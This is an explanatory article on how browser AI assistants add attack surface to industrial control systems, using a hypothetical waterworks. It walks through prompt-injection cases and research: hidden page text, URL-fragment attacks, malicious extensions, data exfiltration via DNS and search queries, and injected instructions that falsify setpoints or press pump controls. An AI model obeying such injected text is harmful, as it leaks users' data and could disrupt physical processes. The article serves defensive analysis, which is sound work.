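# Browser AI assistants and the security of industrial control systems

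## What browser assistants do and where control-system users meet them

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers and networks that runs a physical process, such as treating drinking water or generating power. Operational technology (OT) is a wider term for all the hardware and software that monitors or changes physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT a company uses for email and accounts. A browser assistant is an AI model inside a web browser, either built in by the browser's maker or added by the user. It receives the content of web pages and answers questions about them or acts on them. People who run control systems use the same browsers as everyone else, and some of what they do there reaches machinery. The security question is how much an assistant adds to the ways an outsider could steal a plant's data or disturb its process.

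### A waterworks and its levels

In a hypothetical but ordinary waterworks, a pump lifts treated water into a hilltop tank that feeds the town. A sensor measures the water level in the tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that switches pumps, valves and motors, sits in a cabinet next to the pump. All day, without human help, it reads the sensor, starts the pump when the level drops below a set value and stops it when the tank is full.

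One level above the PLC, people use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to watch and command a whole site or region, in this case the pump station and every other station the utility owns. Their operator screen, called a human-machine interface or HMI, shows a drawing of tanks and pipes with live numbers and buttons. A database called a data historian keeps the readings, so that an engineer can look up when a pump started to run hot. Engineers program the PLC from a computer called the engineering workstation. According to *Compromising Industrial Processes using Web-Based Programmable Logic Controller Malware* (Pickren, Shekari and colleagues, 2024), they write the program in a control language such as ladder diagram, the workstation compiles it, and the PLC runs the result.

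The Purdue model is the usual way to map industrial networks. It sorts equipment into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the company's business networks at the top. The levels below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. The engineering workstation's place at level 3 comes from Pickren and colleagues.

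| Level | What sits there | In the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Tank sensor, pump motor, valves |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC, and any web page it serves |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA software, operator screen at the plant |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian, engineering workstation |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The engineer's laptop, webmail, company files |

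Supplier websites are on the public internet, outside the scheme. The remote-access portal, a website where staff log in to reach plant machines from elsewhere, sits on the boundary between levels 3 and 4. Most of the protection comes from this boundary. Pickren and colleagues write that equipment at level 2 and below connects only to the industrial network, so it typically has no route to the internet. Level 3 is less isolated because it often contains "dual-homed" machines, which have one connection to the office network and another to the plant.

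### The browser on the engineer's laptop

The waterworks engineer has four tabs open in one browser: webmail, a pump supplier's support site for a manual or firmware file, the remote-access portal, and a pump page opened through that portal. The pump page shows the pump's speed and pressure and has a button to stop it. It is a control interface, meaning any screen or web page from which a person can read or change process values.

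PLC makers added small web servers to their controllers so that any device with a browser could do what used to require proprietary software. Pickren and colleagues, who study malware that hides in the pages these servers host, found that virtually every major vendor now includes a web server in its flagship PLC. A household opens its router's web page once, at set-up, but plant staff use PLC pages for continuous monitoring and control, on tablets, smartphones and wall-mounted panels that may show the same page round the clock. As a result, browsers are found at every layer of a modern plant. This evidence covers what vendors sell, so it is unclear how many plants have switched the web server on, or how many let an office laptop reach it. The invented waterworks has switched its server on and lets office laptops reach it.

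The rest of the engineer's browser work is less risky. A dashboard that charts data from the historian usually only displays values, so clicking on it doesn't operate any equipment. Support tickets and email affect the plant only through what people do after reading them. The web portals of industrial remote-management devices are more worrying. Pickren and colleagues cite a scan of the public internet by Sasaki and colleagues, which found that these portals were often exposed to the internet without basic security measures.

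When the engineer logs in to a website, the site starts a session, a period during which it accepts requests from that browser as the engineer's own. The requests usually don't show whether the engineer or a piece of software clicked the button.

A browser session can also span several levels of the Purdue model. CISA and its partners place large language models, the kind of AI behind browser assistants, typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the company has exported from the plant. That description fits an office chatbot better than an assistant in the engineer's browser, which runs on a level 4 laptop while the page open in the browser comes from level 1. This can happen without anyone at the utility deciding to put AI in the plant.

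### Three degrees of assistant

The least capable kind of assistant answers questions about the open page. An engineer might open a long pump manual, ask for the maximum inlet pressure and get a short answer in a side panel. A wrong answer does harm only if the engineer believes it.

Assistants with a second level of access also read connected mail and files. If an engineer asks which firmware version the supplier recommended in the spring, the assistant searches the engineer's mailbox and the company's shared documents. It can read not just one page but years of correspondence, which at a utility may well include network drawings and maintenance schedules. It also reads text from many more people, since anyone with the engineer's address can send them an email.

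An acting assistant, the third degree, can click, type, navigate or call tools (functions that other software offers to the model). If the engineer asks it to log a fault with the supplier, it opens the support site, fills in the form and submits it. If the pump page is open in the same browser, the assistant can also click "Stop" there, unless a permission setting or a confirmation step prevents it.

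One side panel usually offers all of these degrees, and a setting, licence or monthly subscription determines how much it can do. An engineer who has only asked for summaries may therefore be using an assistant that can also take actions.

### What the makers offer in late 2026

Google's Gemini in Chrome can both read web pages and act on them. Opening it shares the current tab by default, and the user can add up to ten more open tabs, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. If one of those tabs is a Google Docs page, Gemini may access the user's account to read the entire document, not just the part shown in the tab. Its auto browse feature carries out tasks across the user's open tabs, can draw on connected apps such as Google Workspace and, with permission, can have Google's password manager sign it in to websites, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for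 you with auto browse*. Google suggests using it for restaurant bookings, shopping and travel. Auto browse started in January 2026 on Google's more expensive subscriptions. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported on 4 December that AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India now have it as well.

The default settings on company accounts probably matter more to a waterworks than consumer prices do. Google (2026) told administrators in June that Gemini in Chrome is on for organisations using Google Workspace, its business suite, unless they had already disabled it. Each employee still has to opt in at first use. Google has also made auto browse available to eligible Workspace users in the United States, and one of its example tasks is entering data into a company's customer database.

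Copilot in Microsoft Edge answers questions about the open page and, for subscribers to Microsoft 365 Copilot Premium, draws on the organisation's own files. Microsoft also offers two assistants that can act on web pages, at different stages of release. Browse with Copilot can navigate sites and complete forms, but in early December 2026 Microsoft still described it as a limited preview for organisations that had opted in, with administrators choosing the permitted sites. Copilot Cowork, which works from Edge's side pane and carries out tasks across several web pages, is further along. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), reported from Microsoft's Ignite conference in November that Cowork in Edge is now generally available to holders of a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, who pay by usage. Microsoft promotes Cowork to businesses in *The enterprise browser for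 secure AI at work* and promises approval prompts for sensitive actions. An engineer working from a home computer will encounter Copilot anyway, because Microsoft has been building its functions directly into Edge on desktop and mobile since May.

OpenAI scheduled its own browser, Atlas, to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved the browser's functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. ChatGPT can now act in three browsers, and the choice between them matters a great deal to a control-system user. The desktop app has a built-in browser with its own cookies and logins, so it starts out logged in to no sites. A cloud browser runs remotely and should therefore be unable to open a pump page that exists only on the plant's network. The Chrome extension works with the user's existing profile,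 open tabs and signed-in sessions, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. On the waterworks laptop, that includes the portal and the pump page once the engineer allows those sites. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists reading an internal dashboard and using page controls among the things ChatGPT can do in Chrome.

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that Anthropic sells to subscribers on any paid plan. It reads, clicks, types and fills in forms, and it can repeat a task on a schedule. The side panel version, still in beta, also works with connectors to other services on most plans. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that it starts in a mode where Claude works on its own, checks each action for safety and asks for approval only when it judges that approval is needed. On the product page, Anthropic advises users to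 keep the extension away from anything involving credentials, which seems to include remote-access portals.

Perplexity, a search company, makes a browser called Comet. TechSpot reports that it answers questions about whatever is on the screen and takes actions by voice command, and that a companion service, Perplexity Computer, connects to Gmail, Slack and hundreds of other tools. Comet still answers questions as before, but since September users have had to spend paid Computer credits to let the assistant control the browser, according to Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*.

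### From page text to a click

All of these products use much the same underlying mechanism. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes it, based on a year of running a commercial browser agent.

The model cannot view a web page directly, so other software first has to convert the page into input it can process. The page's raw code is a poor choice because it is so long. In Vardanyan's example, a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes up more than 100 lines. The accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers, is a better source. It represents the same field with two entries, a heading numbered 38 and a text box numbered 39. The software can instead give the model a screenshot, and some systems use both the tree and a screenshot.

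The assistant's software then sends this outline or picture to the model, along with the user's request and the conversation so far. The model often isn't on the user's device. Chrome's auto browse, for example, clicks on the user's own device while its model runs in the cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026).

The model also returns text. If the engineer asked a question, the side panel displays the answer. If the engineer asked for an action, the model returns a tool call, a short structured command. In the example, this contains the word "type", the number 39 and the characters to enter. The browser carries out the command, the page changes, and the software takes a fresh snapshot for the model's next step. The loop repeats until the task is done. Every step would be the same if the field were a pressure limit on the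 pump page. The permissions Anthropic asks for at installation reflect the two halves of this loop. One lets Claude read text on web pages, and another lets it click, type and take screenshots.

In the built-in browser of OpenAI's desktop app, ChatGPT can use tools that some web pages provide, so it doesn't have to search for buttons. Everywhere else, the assistant has to find the right control and can miss it. Vardanyan reports that models working from screenshots often failed to click the right day in a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide. Models working from the accessibility tree had trouble with unlabeled buttons and could click on something behind an open dialog box. The tree also can't list separate buttons on a page that draws its contents as one continuous graphic, and an operator screen with an animated diagram of pipes could easily be such a page. Vardanyan's own agent, which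 combined both methods, completed about 85% of 53 browser challenges, compared with 95.7% for people. Those are a vendor's figures from 2025, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap. For the waterworks engineer, a wrong click by the assistant could operate a pump, even with no attacker involved.

An attacker would be more interested in the step before the click, when the model receives the supplier's web page, the email from a stranger and the engineer's request as one input. The model has to work out from the text which words are instructions from its user.

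## Prompt injection through pages, emails and documents

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text in content that an assistant reads, and the assistant follows it as if it were the user's instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types to the model. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the text in a web page, email or file that the model later processes for somebody else. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The applicant has no access to that system, but the line reaches it when the recruiter asks it to score the CV. The waterworks engineer mostly has to worry about the indirect form, which is what "prompt injection" means from here on.

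A forum post is a prompt injection when it makes the assistant do something the engineer didn't ask for, such as searching the mailbox or giving a number that contradicts the manual open on the screen. If the post only gives the wrong pressure limit for a pump and the assistant repeats it, that is not an injection, because the assistant has correctly summarised a bad source.

### One stream of text

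Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack almost 30 years old in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's entry so that the database never runs the entry as a command. David C argues that language models cannot be fixed this way. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Nothing in that process treats an instruction differently from data, so prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

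Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags that record whether it came from the user, from a tool such as a page reader, or from the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

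The researchers then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening and found that its output depended far more on how the text sounded than on how it was tagged. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags.

This matters for attacks because a web page's author controls the style of its text. Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page. A plain hidden command to upload the file worked in 0–2% of attempts on most models and in 26% on the weakest. When they added a forged passage in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to 56–70%. In a further test, they reworded such forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%.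 The researchers conclude that models had memorised familiar attacks without learning to track where text comes from. Their targets were OpenAI models from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for today's assistants.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) approaches the same problem mathematically. It considers a detector that uses the model's internal representation of a text to decide whether the text is trusted or untrusted. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time, and an attacker can keep rewording a text in search of a version that it misclassifies.

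The error reaches zero only if the two kinds never overlap. They do overlap for single tokens, because the word "open" enters the model as the same list of numbers whether it comes from a manual or from the engineer. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap deeper in the model, where each token's representation reflects its context as well. Ye and colleagues' probes make that assumption plausible but don't prove it. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of perfect prevention, so a model could still resist nearly every attack. It also doesn't apply to systems in which a separate program, outside the model, decides which actions to allow.

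Tags and warnings reduce the risk but don't remove it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and a browser assistant's privileges are the engineer's logins.

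### Four attacks that resemble it

Brave, a browser maker, demonstrated a typical prompt injection on Perplexity's Comet. According to SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack*, the researchers hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The assistant went to the user's email and sent messages from it to an outside server. At a waterworks, similar instructions could be hidden in a reply on a pump supplier's support forum.

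**Phishing** deceives a person. The attacker emails the waterworks engineer a link to a copy of the remote-access portal, and the engineer types in a password. This works just as well on a computer with no assistant. An attacker can also combine phishing with prompt injection by injecting an instruction that makes the assistant show the fake login link.

Cross-site scripting exploits a faulty website. If the supplier's forum fails to strip program code out of posts, the engineer's browser runs an attacker's code as though it came from the forum. Until the forum's owner repairs the fault, the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops a script from one website reading another's data, keeps the code away from the engineer's webmail. Prompt injection doesn't need a fault in the forum, because the injected instruction is ordinary prose. The same-origin policy doesn't stop it either, because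 the assistant has legitimate access to both sites. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such attacks as functionally similar to cross-site scripting and attributes them to inadequate isolation. The effect is similar, but stripping code from posts doesn't remove instructions written in prose.

**Jailbreaking** is an attack by the user, who tries to get around the rules set by the assistant's maker. For example, a contractor with a grudge might type an invented story to get instructions for wrecking a pump, which the assistant was trained to withhold. An injected request may break none of these rules, since sending an email or changing a number is normal work when the engineer asks for it. Attackers can also combine the two methods. *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, from The Next Web, describes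 a page that undermines the assistant's assumption that it is acting in the real world and gets it to leak passwords.

**Tampering by a malicious extension** bypasses the model's judgement. Gal Weizman of Forever Security demonstrated this with BragJack, disclosed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that the part of each assistant that runs inside the browser accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com in Chrome. Weizman's extension used two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to alter the browser's network traffic, to insert its own code into that page. It could then give the assistant commands as if it were the vendor.

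Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, calls the technique "Prompt Forcing" and contrasts it with classic prompt injection. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would be vulnerable to it, because the false instructions arrive through the channel meant for real ones.

In Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could direct the assistant's actions. Comet was the worst affected because the extension could also read local files there. In Chrome, the extension couldn't direct the assistant, but it could read files on the computer, take screenshots and switch on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings on the other three products are based on Forever Security's own account, and The Hacker News reports no criminal use of the technique.

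The attacker's extension must already be running in the victim's browser. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) covers 19 malicious extensions for Chrome and Edge, though these targeted cryptocurrency. An extension with permission to change the pump page could alter its readings or press its buttons without any assistant, so BragJack adds less risk for a control-system user on that page than in local files and whatever the assistant can reach.

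### How the text gets in

The simplest method is to put instructions in text that the reader can't see. A page's author can make the text the same colour as the background, or put it in a comment in the page's code, which the browser doesn't display. The assistant's software may still collect it. Giving the model a screenshot instead doesn't solve the problem. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reports that Comet's assistant could read instructions in images that people couldn't make out.

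HashJack hides instructions for the assistant in a web address, after the # sign. This part of the address, called the fragment, normally tells the browser which part of a page to scroll to, and the browser doesn't send it to the website. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, found that some assistants received the full address, including the fragment, and followed instructions in it. An attacker could therefore use any legitimate website without breaking into it. The website's logs record only the address without the fragment, and companies' network inspection tools detect nothing unusual in that address.

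At the waterworks, the attack could start with a helpful forum answer that links to the pump maker's real website. The link opens the right page, and the instruction takes effect when the engineer asks the assistant a question about the page.

Simonovich, a researcher at the network-security company Cato Networks, got HashJack to work on Comet, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome, but not on Claude's extension or OpenAI's Atlas. On Copilot and Gemini, the attack changed what the assistant told the user, but only Comet went on to send data out by itself. Microsoft and Perplexity had applied fixes by the time Simonovich published in November 2025. Google had classed the behaviour as intended and low in severity, and had not changed it.

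Email and calendar entries are a more direct route than web pages, because a stranger can send text to the assistant without waiting for the engineer to visit a page. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity Labs showed attacks on five products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough for an attack, and that the victim clicked nothing. In one demonstration, Claude in Chrome processed a crafted email, according to PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, which adds that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation. Attachments can also carry injected text, and an assistant that opens one reads all of it, including parts the engineer would skip.

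A control-system user meets most of these channels in a normal week:

| What the engineer opens | Who can put text in it | Where an instruction could sit |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment manual | The maker, or anyone who hosts a copy | Invisible text in the file, or the link that leads to it |
| Data sheet for a part | The maker or a distributor | Notes to tables, small print |
| Supplier support ticket | Supplier staff, and anyone whose message they paste in | Quoted emails, attachments |
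| Forum answer about a fault | Anyone with an account | Collapsed or hidden text, links |
| Invitation to a maintenance visit | Anyone with the engineer's address | The description field |

Forum answers and invitations are the easiest to abuse because strangers can write them. To plant text in a manual on the manufacturer's own site, an attacker would have to break into the site or bribe someone, unless they could use a trick like HashJack instead. Old equipment is probably a weak point, because manufacturers may stop hosting manuals for pumps and controllers that are still in use, and engineers then download copies from whatever site a search turns up.

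The table is based on reasoning about who can write in each place. The HashJack tests used demonstration pages for subjects such as banking, medicine and a smart doorbell, and Brave's test used Reddit. The closest evidence for the kinds of documents a plant handles comes from a study that didn't involve browsers.

### When the spec sheet lies

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Purdue University researchers Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested what happens when a language model turns one industrial document into another. Two of the six tasks were to write maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, and to convert an equipment data sheet into a standard machine-readable format. The other four dealt with chemical hazard summaries, supplier quotes, quality inspections and customs forms. Because real documents of this kind are often confidential, the researchers had models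 generate five for each task and then corrected them by hand.

They placed the attack text either inside the source document (passive injection) or at the end of the prompt (active injection). Only passive injection matches the case of an engineer who opens a data sheet containing attack text. Each attack had one of five aims: to override the original instructions, omit information, falsify a fact, break the required format, or leak private information.

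Attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. (The design as described would give 4,500, so the paper's account of it is incomplete somewhere.) Passive injections succeeded 57.0% of the time and active ones 73.2%. The differences between models were much larger, as these averages over both methods show:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% |
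| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The first three are small, older models that anyone can download, and they raise the overall average. GPT-4o is also old. The Claude model is the closest to what a browser assistant would use today, although the paper gives its version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. Quoting 65.1% as the risk to an engineer with a current assistant would be a serious mistake.

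Falsification worked on Claude in 45% of trials and on GPT-4o in every trial, although Claude resisted nearly all the other attacks (0% of overrides and 5% of omissions succeeded). Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsifying instruction looks harmless because it tells the model only that some fact is wrong and needs changing. Technical paperwork routinely includes real corrections, such as a supplier's notice replacing a misprinted torque value, and a model that ignored them would be a poor assistant.

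Even the 45% may be too high. A program searched each output for telltale text from the attack. In one procurement trial, Claude reported that the document contained an instruction to change the price to $0.01 and said it had used the real price instead. A search for the false price could count that warning as a successful attack. The opposite problem occurred in another trial, where Claude flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious but leaked it by printing it in the warning.

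The study tested document generation through plain text files. No model browsed the web or clicked anything, so the study did not measure hijacked actions. But a browser assistant also reads a technical document and writes a shorter one when an engineer asks for a summary.

### An assistant that can only summarise

Suppose the waterworks turns off every feature that lets the assistant act, leaving only a side panel that answers questions. The engineer opens a pump manual through a link in a forum and asks the assistant for the maximum inlet pressure. The manual lists 6 bar, but an instruction hidden in the link makes the assistant answer 10 bar. The engineer enters 10 bar as the controller's alarm setpoint, so no alarm sounds at 8 bar, even though that exceeds the pump's limit. The attack works without the assistant having access to the controller, because the engineer makes the change.

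Researchers have produced the first half of this chain in other fields. In Simonovich's HashJack tests, all three affected assistants gave a false drug dose while the user was looking at a trusted medical page. On a smart doorbell's support page, they also advised the user to weaken the device's defences by opening a network port and installing an attacker's access key. These attacks didn't require an assistant that can take actions itself. Similar advice about a remote-access device at a pump station would be more dangerous.

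Much less evidence supports the second half, in which a person believes the answer and acts on it. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) reports that users rated AI summaries 7.2 out of 10 for trustworthiness and raw web content 4.1. Cohen is chief technology officer of a company that sells browser security, and a trust rating doesn't show whether someone would change a setpoint. The paper also reports a 73% attack success rate for page summaries, but the test counted a success when the assistant took a planted action, such as clicking a hidden link, and didn't measure how often a summary contained a false number. An experienced operator may well notice that 10 bar is wrong for a familiar pump, but a contractor on a first visit probably wouldn't.

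This is arguably an old risk. Engineers have long dealt with misprinted manuals, bad forum advice and con artists on the phone. To do harm, a manipulated answer must still get past a person, who can reject it, and any limits the plant has built into its controllers. Assistants also make mistakes without any attacker, so a plant that lets staff use them already needs a rule about checking their answers.

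But these attacks lack the usual signs of fraud. Staff learn to check the sender of an email and the address of a website, and here both can be genuine. A forged manual can be found and compared with the original, but a HashJack attack leaves the manual correct, so anyone who investigates the wrong setpoint may conclude that the engineer misread it. The attacker also chooses the false value, so it can be both plausible and harmful, whereas an assistant's accidental errors are often implausible or harmless. The instruction can also apply only to a particular question, leaving every other answer correct.

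On balance, the false summary is a new way to cause an old problem, human error based on bad advice. For a single number, it needs no new protection, so calling it a new category of risk would be misleading. The engineer can check the limit in the manual, which takes a minute and also catches the assistant's innocent errors.

Procedures are harder to check. An injected instruction can make the assistant leave out a step, such as closing an isolation valve before opening a pump. In Watson and colleagues' study, attacks that suppressed information succeeded in 27% of trials with maintenance work orders and 78% with quality inspections. When a step is missing, the engineer has no suspicious value to look up. The only reliable check is to read the whole original procedure, which the engineer wanted to avoid by using the assistant.

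## Threat models: the attackers, assets and boundaries assumed

A threat model is a statement of who attacks, what they can do, what they want and which boundaries should stop them. Two sets of threat models apply to the waterworks engineer's laptop. Browser researchers wrote one, mostly to address data theft, and control-system specialists wrote the other to keep intruders away from machinery. If a sentence in a forum post leads an assistant to stop a pump, the attack starts in the area the browser models cover and ends in the area the control-system models cover.

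### Four zones and four ways to cross them

Trail of Bits, a security company, published its threat model in January 2026 after breaking into several browsers whose AI assistants can take actions. It didn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure, so outsiders can't check which browsers still have the flaws.

The threat model has four trust zones. The chat context is the part of the assistant on the user's computer, including the conversation so far and the loop that picks the next step. Third-party servers run the AI model if another company provides it. Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages. The engineer's webmail, support site, remote-access portal and pump page are therefore four browsing origins, and the threat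 model has no special zone for a page that controls machinery.

Every tool the assistant can use moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes.

INJECTION brings untrusted text into the chat context. The researchers planted text in a note on the code-sharing site GitHub and in a PDF, and got the assistant to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon or to recommend a company that doesn't exist. The note also told the assistant to summarize it as a document about butterflies, which would reassure a user who asked for a summary to check it. At the waterworks, a doctored data sheet could make the assistant recommend a fake distributor for replacement pump seals.

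CTX_IN ("context in") brings private data from a website into the chat. The assistants reused the user's login cookies, so an injected instruction could send them to a service where the user was logged in and have them read a name off the page. In another test, the assistant searched for nearby restaurants and worked out the user's city from the personalised results. The engineer's assistant could similarly open the remote-access portal and copy the list of pump stations into the chat. The list would then also reach the company that runs the AI model, which some utilities would object to even without an attacker.

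REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") moves data the other way, from the chat into a website or the browser's records. The researchers made a page containing a login link of the kind websites email to users, which logs in whoever opens it. When the user asked the assistant to summarize the page, it opened the link and silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. An engineer logged in this way on the pump supplier's site might upload a controller's configuration file to a support ticket that the attacker can read. Pressing "Stop" on the pump page also fits this class's definition, because it changes something on a browsing origin, but Trail of Bits' own examples, logins and false entries in the browsing history, are much milder.

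CTX_OUT ("context out") sends data out of the chat. In the simplest demonstration, the assistant added the user's name to the end of a web address and opened that address, which sent the name to the attacker's server. The engineer's assistant could send a pump station's name or a tank level in the same way.

The researchers found two ways to get stolen data out of an assistant that is allowed to open only approved sites. In the first, they had the assistant open a made-up address under an approved site, with the stolen text in front of "wikipedia.org". No such page exists, but the computer still looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, and anyone who can watch unencrypted lookups can read the text. In the second, they had the assistant search Google for the stolen data along with some very rare words, and then saw the search in Google's Search Console,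 a tool for website owners. Most attackers can't watch the victim's network traffic, as the DNS method requires. The search method takes little more than a website, so it is probably the greater worry for a utility that blocks unknown addresses but allows Google.

The classes do more damage in combination. INJECTION alone produces a false answer. Combined with CTX_OUT, it leaks the conversation, and with CTX_IN as well, it leaks private data from any site where the user is logged in. Sometimes the attack needs only one site. In one test, the researchers sent a malicious direct message on Instagram, and when the recipient asked for a summary of the page, the assistant collected contact names and pieces of other messages. A supplier's ticket system that shows messages from several people would be open to the same attack.

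Trail of Bits also warns that many of these browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An injected instruction could therefore send the assistant to a page that exploits a known flaw and takes over the whole browser. The waterworks would then have an ordinary intruder on an office laptop, which its existing security plans should cover.

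### Stopping a pump without stealing anything

The best-known threat model for browser assistants is simpler. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily trick an assistant that has all three into stealing data. The engineer's assistant has them if it can read the mailbox, open forum posts and submit forms.

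An attacker needs all three to steal data, but not to stop a pump. Suppose the utility disconnects the assistant from mail and files and somehow blocks every route by which data could leave. An attacker could still post instructions on a forum for the assistant to press "Stop" on any pump page it finds open. The attacker doesn't need private data, because the goal isn't to learn anything, or an outside connection, because the command goes to a page the engineer is allowed to use. The attack requires only untrusted text and an assistant that can change something.

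Willison lists more than a dozen products with data-theft flaws of this kind and notes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data left. That is a reasonable way to stop an assistant from leaking email, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using the assistant to operate a pump. A utility that used the trifecta as its only checklist could close those routes and wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe to use next to a control interface.

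Private data can still make a physical attack worse. An attacker who knows nothing about the plant can ask only for something crude, such as stopping the pump, and the hilltop tank may hold enough water to supply the town until someone restarts the pump. Choosing a setting that slowly wrecks the pump takes knowledge of the equipment. However, a capable assistant might find the manual and the live readings in the engineer's tabs and choose the setting itself. The attack would then use private data without any of it leaving the utility.

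Willison has acknowledged the limitation. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, writes that the trifecta covers only data theft and that other injection attacks can be nastier. The post welcomes a broader rule from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta argues, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

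- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" includes stopping a pump. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or an equally reliable check to approve what the assistant does.

Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe", when this pair can do harm without any private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. On that reading, the pump page is a sensitive system, so an assistant that reads the forum and can click on the pump page has all three properties and needs supervision.

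That seems the right result, but someone has to decide that the pump page is sensitive, and a browser maker has no obvious way to know what a page on a private network controls. Meta also states that the rule doesn't protect against an assistant's mistakes or misinformation in its answers, so it doesn't cover the false pressure limit that an engineer types in by hand.

### What the plant models assume about a logged-in engineer

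ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. Plants that follow it group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between zones, called conduits. The waterworks might put its PLCs and operator screens in one zone and its office laptops in another, with the remote-access portal on the conduit between them. The conduit can check which computer a command comes from, which device it is going to and what type of traffic it is. These three details are the same whether the engineer or the assistant presses "Stop", so zones and conduits limit only what an approved laptop can reach.

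MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue of what attackers do to control systems. It groups their methods under 12 tactics, from initial access to impact, including disabling a plant's safety responses and interfering with process control. The entry closest to a misused session is *Valid Accounts* (2020), which describes attackers who log in with stolen or default passwords. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the Sandworm group used valid accounts to reach employee workstations that ran operator-screen software. MITRE notes that such attackers may use no malware and instead send legitimate commands in an unintended way.

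The entry's detection advice, which MITRE revised in October 2026, relies on something being wrong with the login. A typical warning sign is an engineer's account logging in from a computer that isn't on the approved list and then connecting to plant equipment. To avoid false alarms, MITRE tells defenders to alert only when the account, device or session violates the approved policy, and to suppress alerts for approved shift work, vendor support and documented remote-access periods. A hijacked assistant on the engineer's own laptop, during the engineer's own shift, would not violate that policy. One of MITRE's checks looks for changes that the account's owner hasn't acknowledged in the plant's change records, but only if they come from an unapproved machine. A plant that also applied this check to approved machines might catch the assistant.

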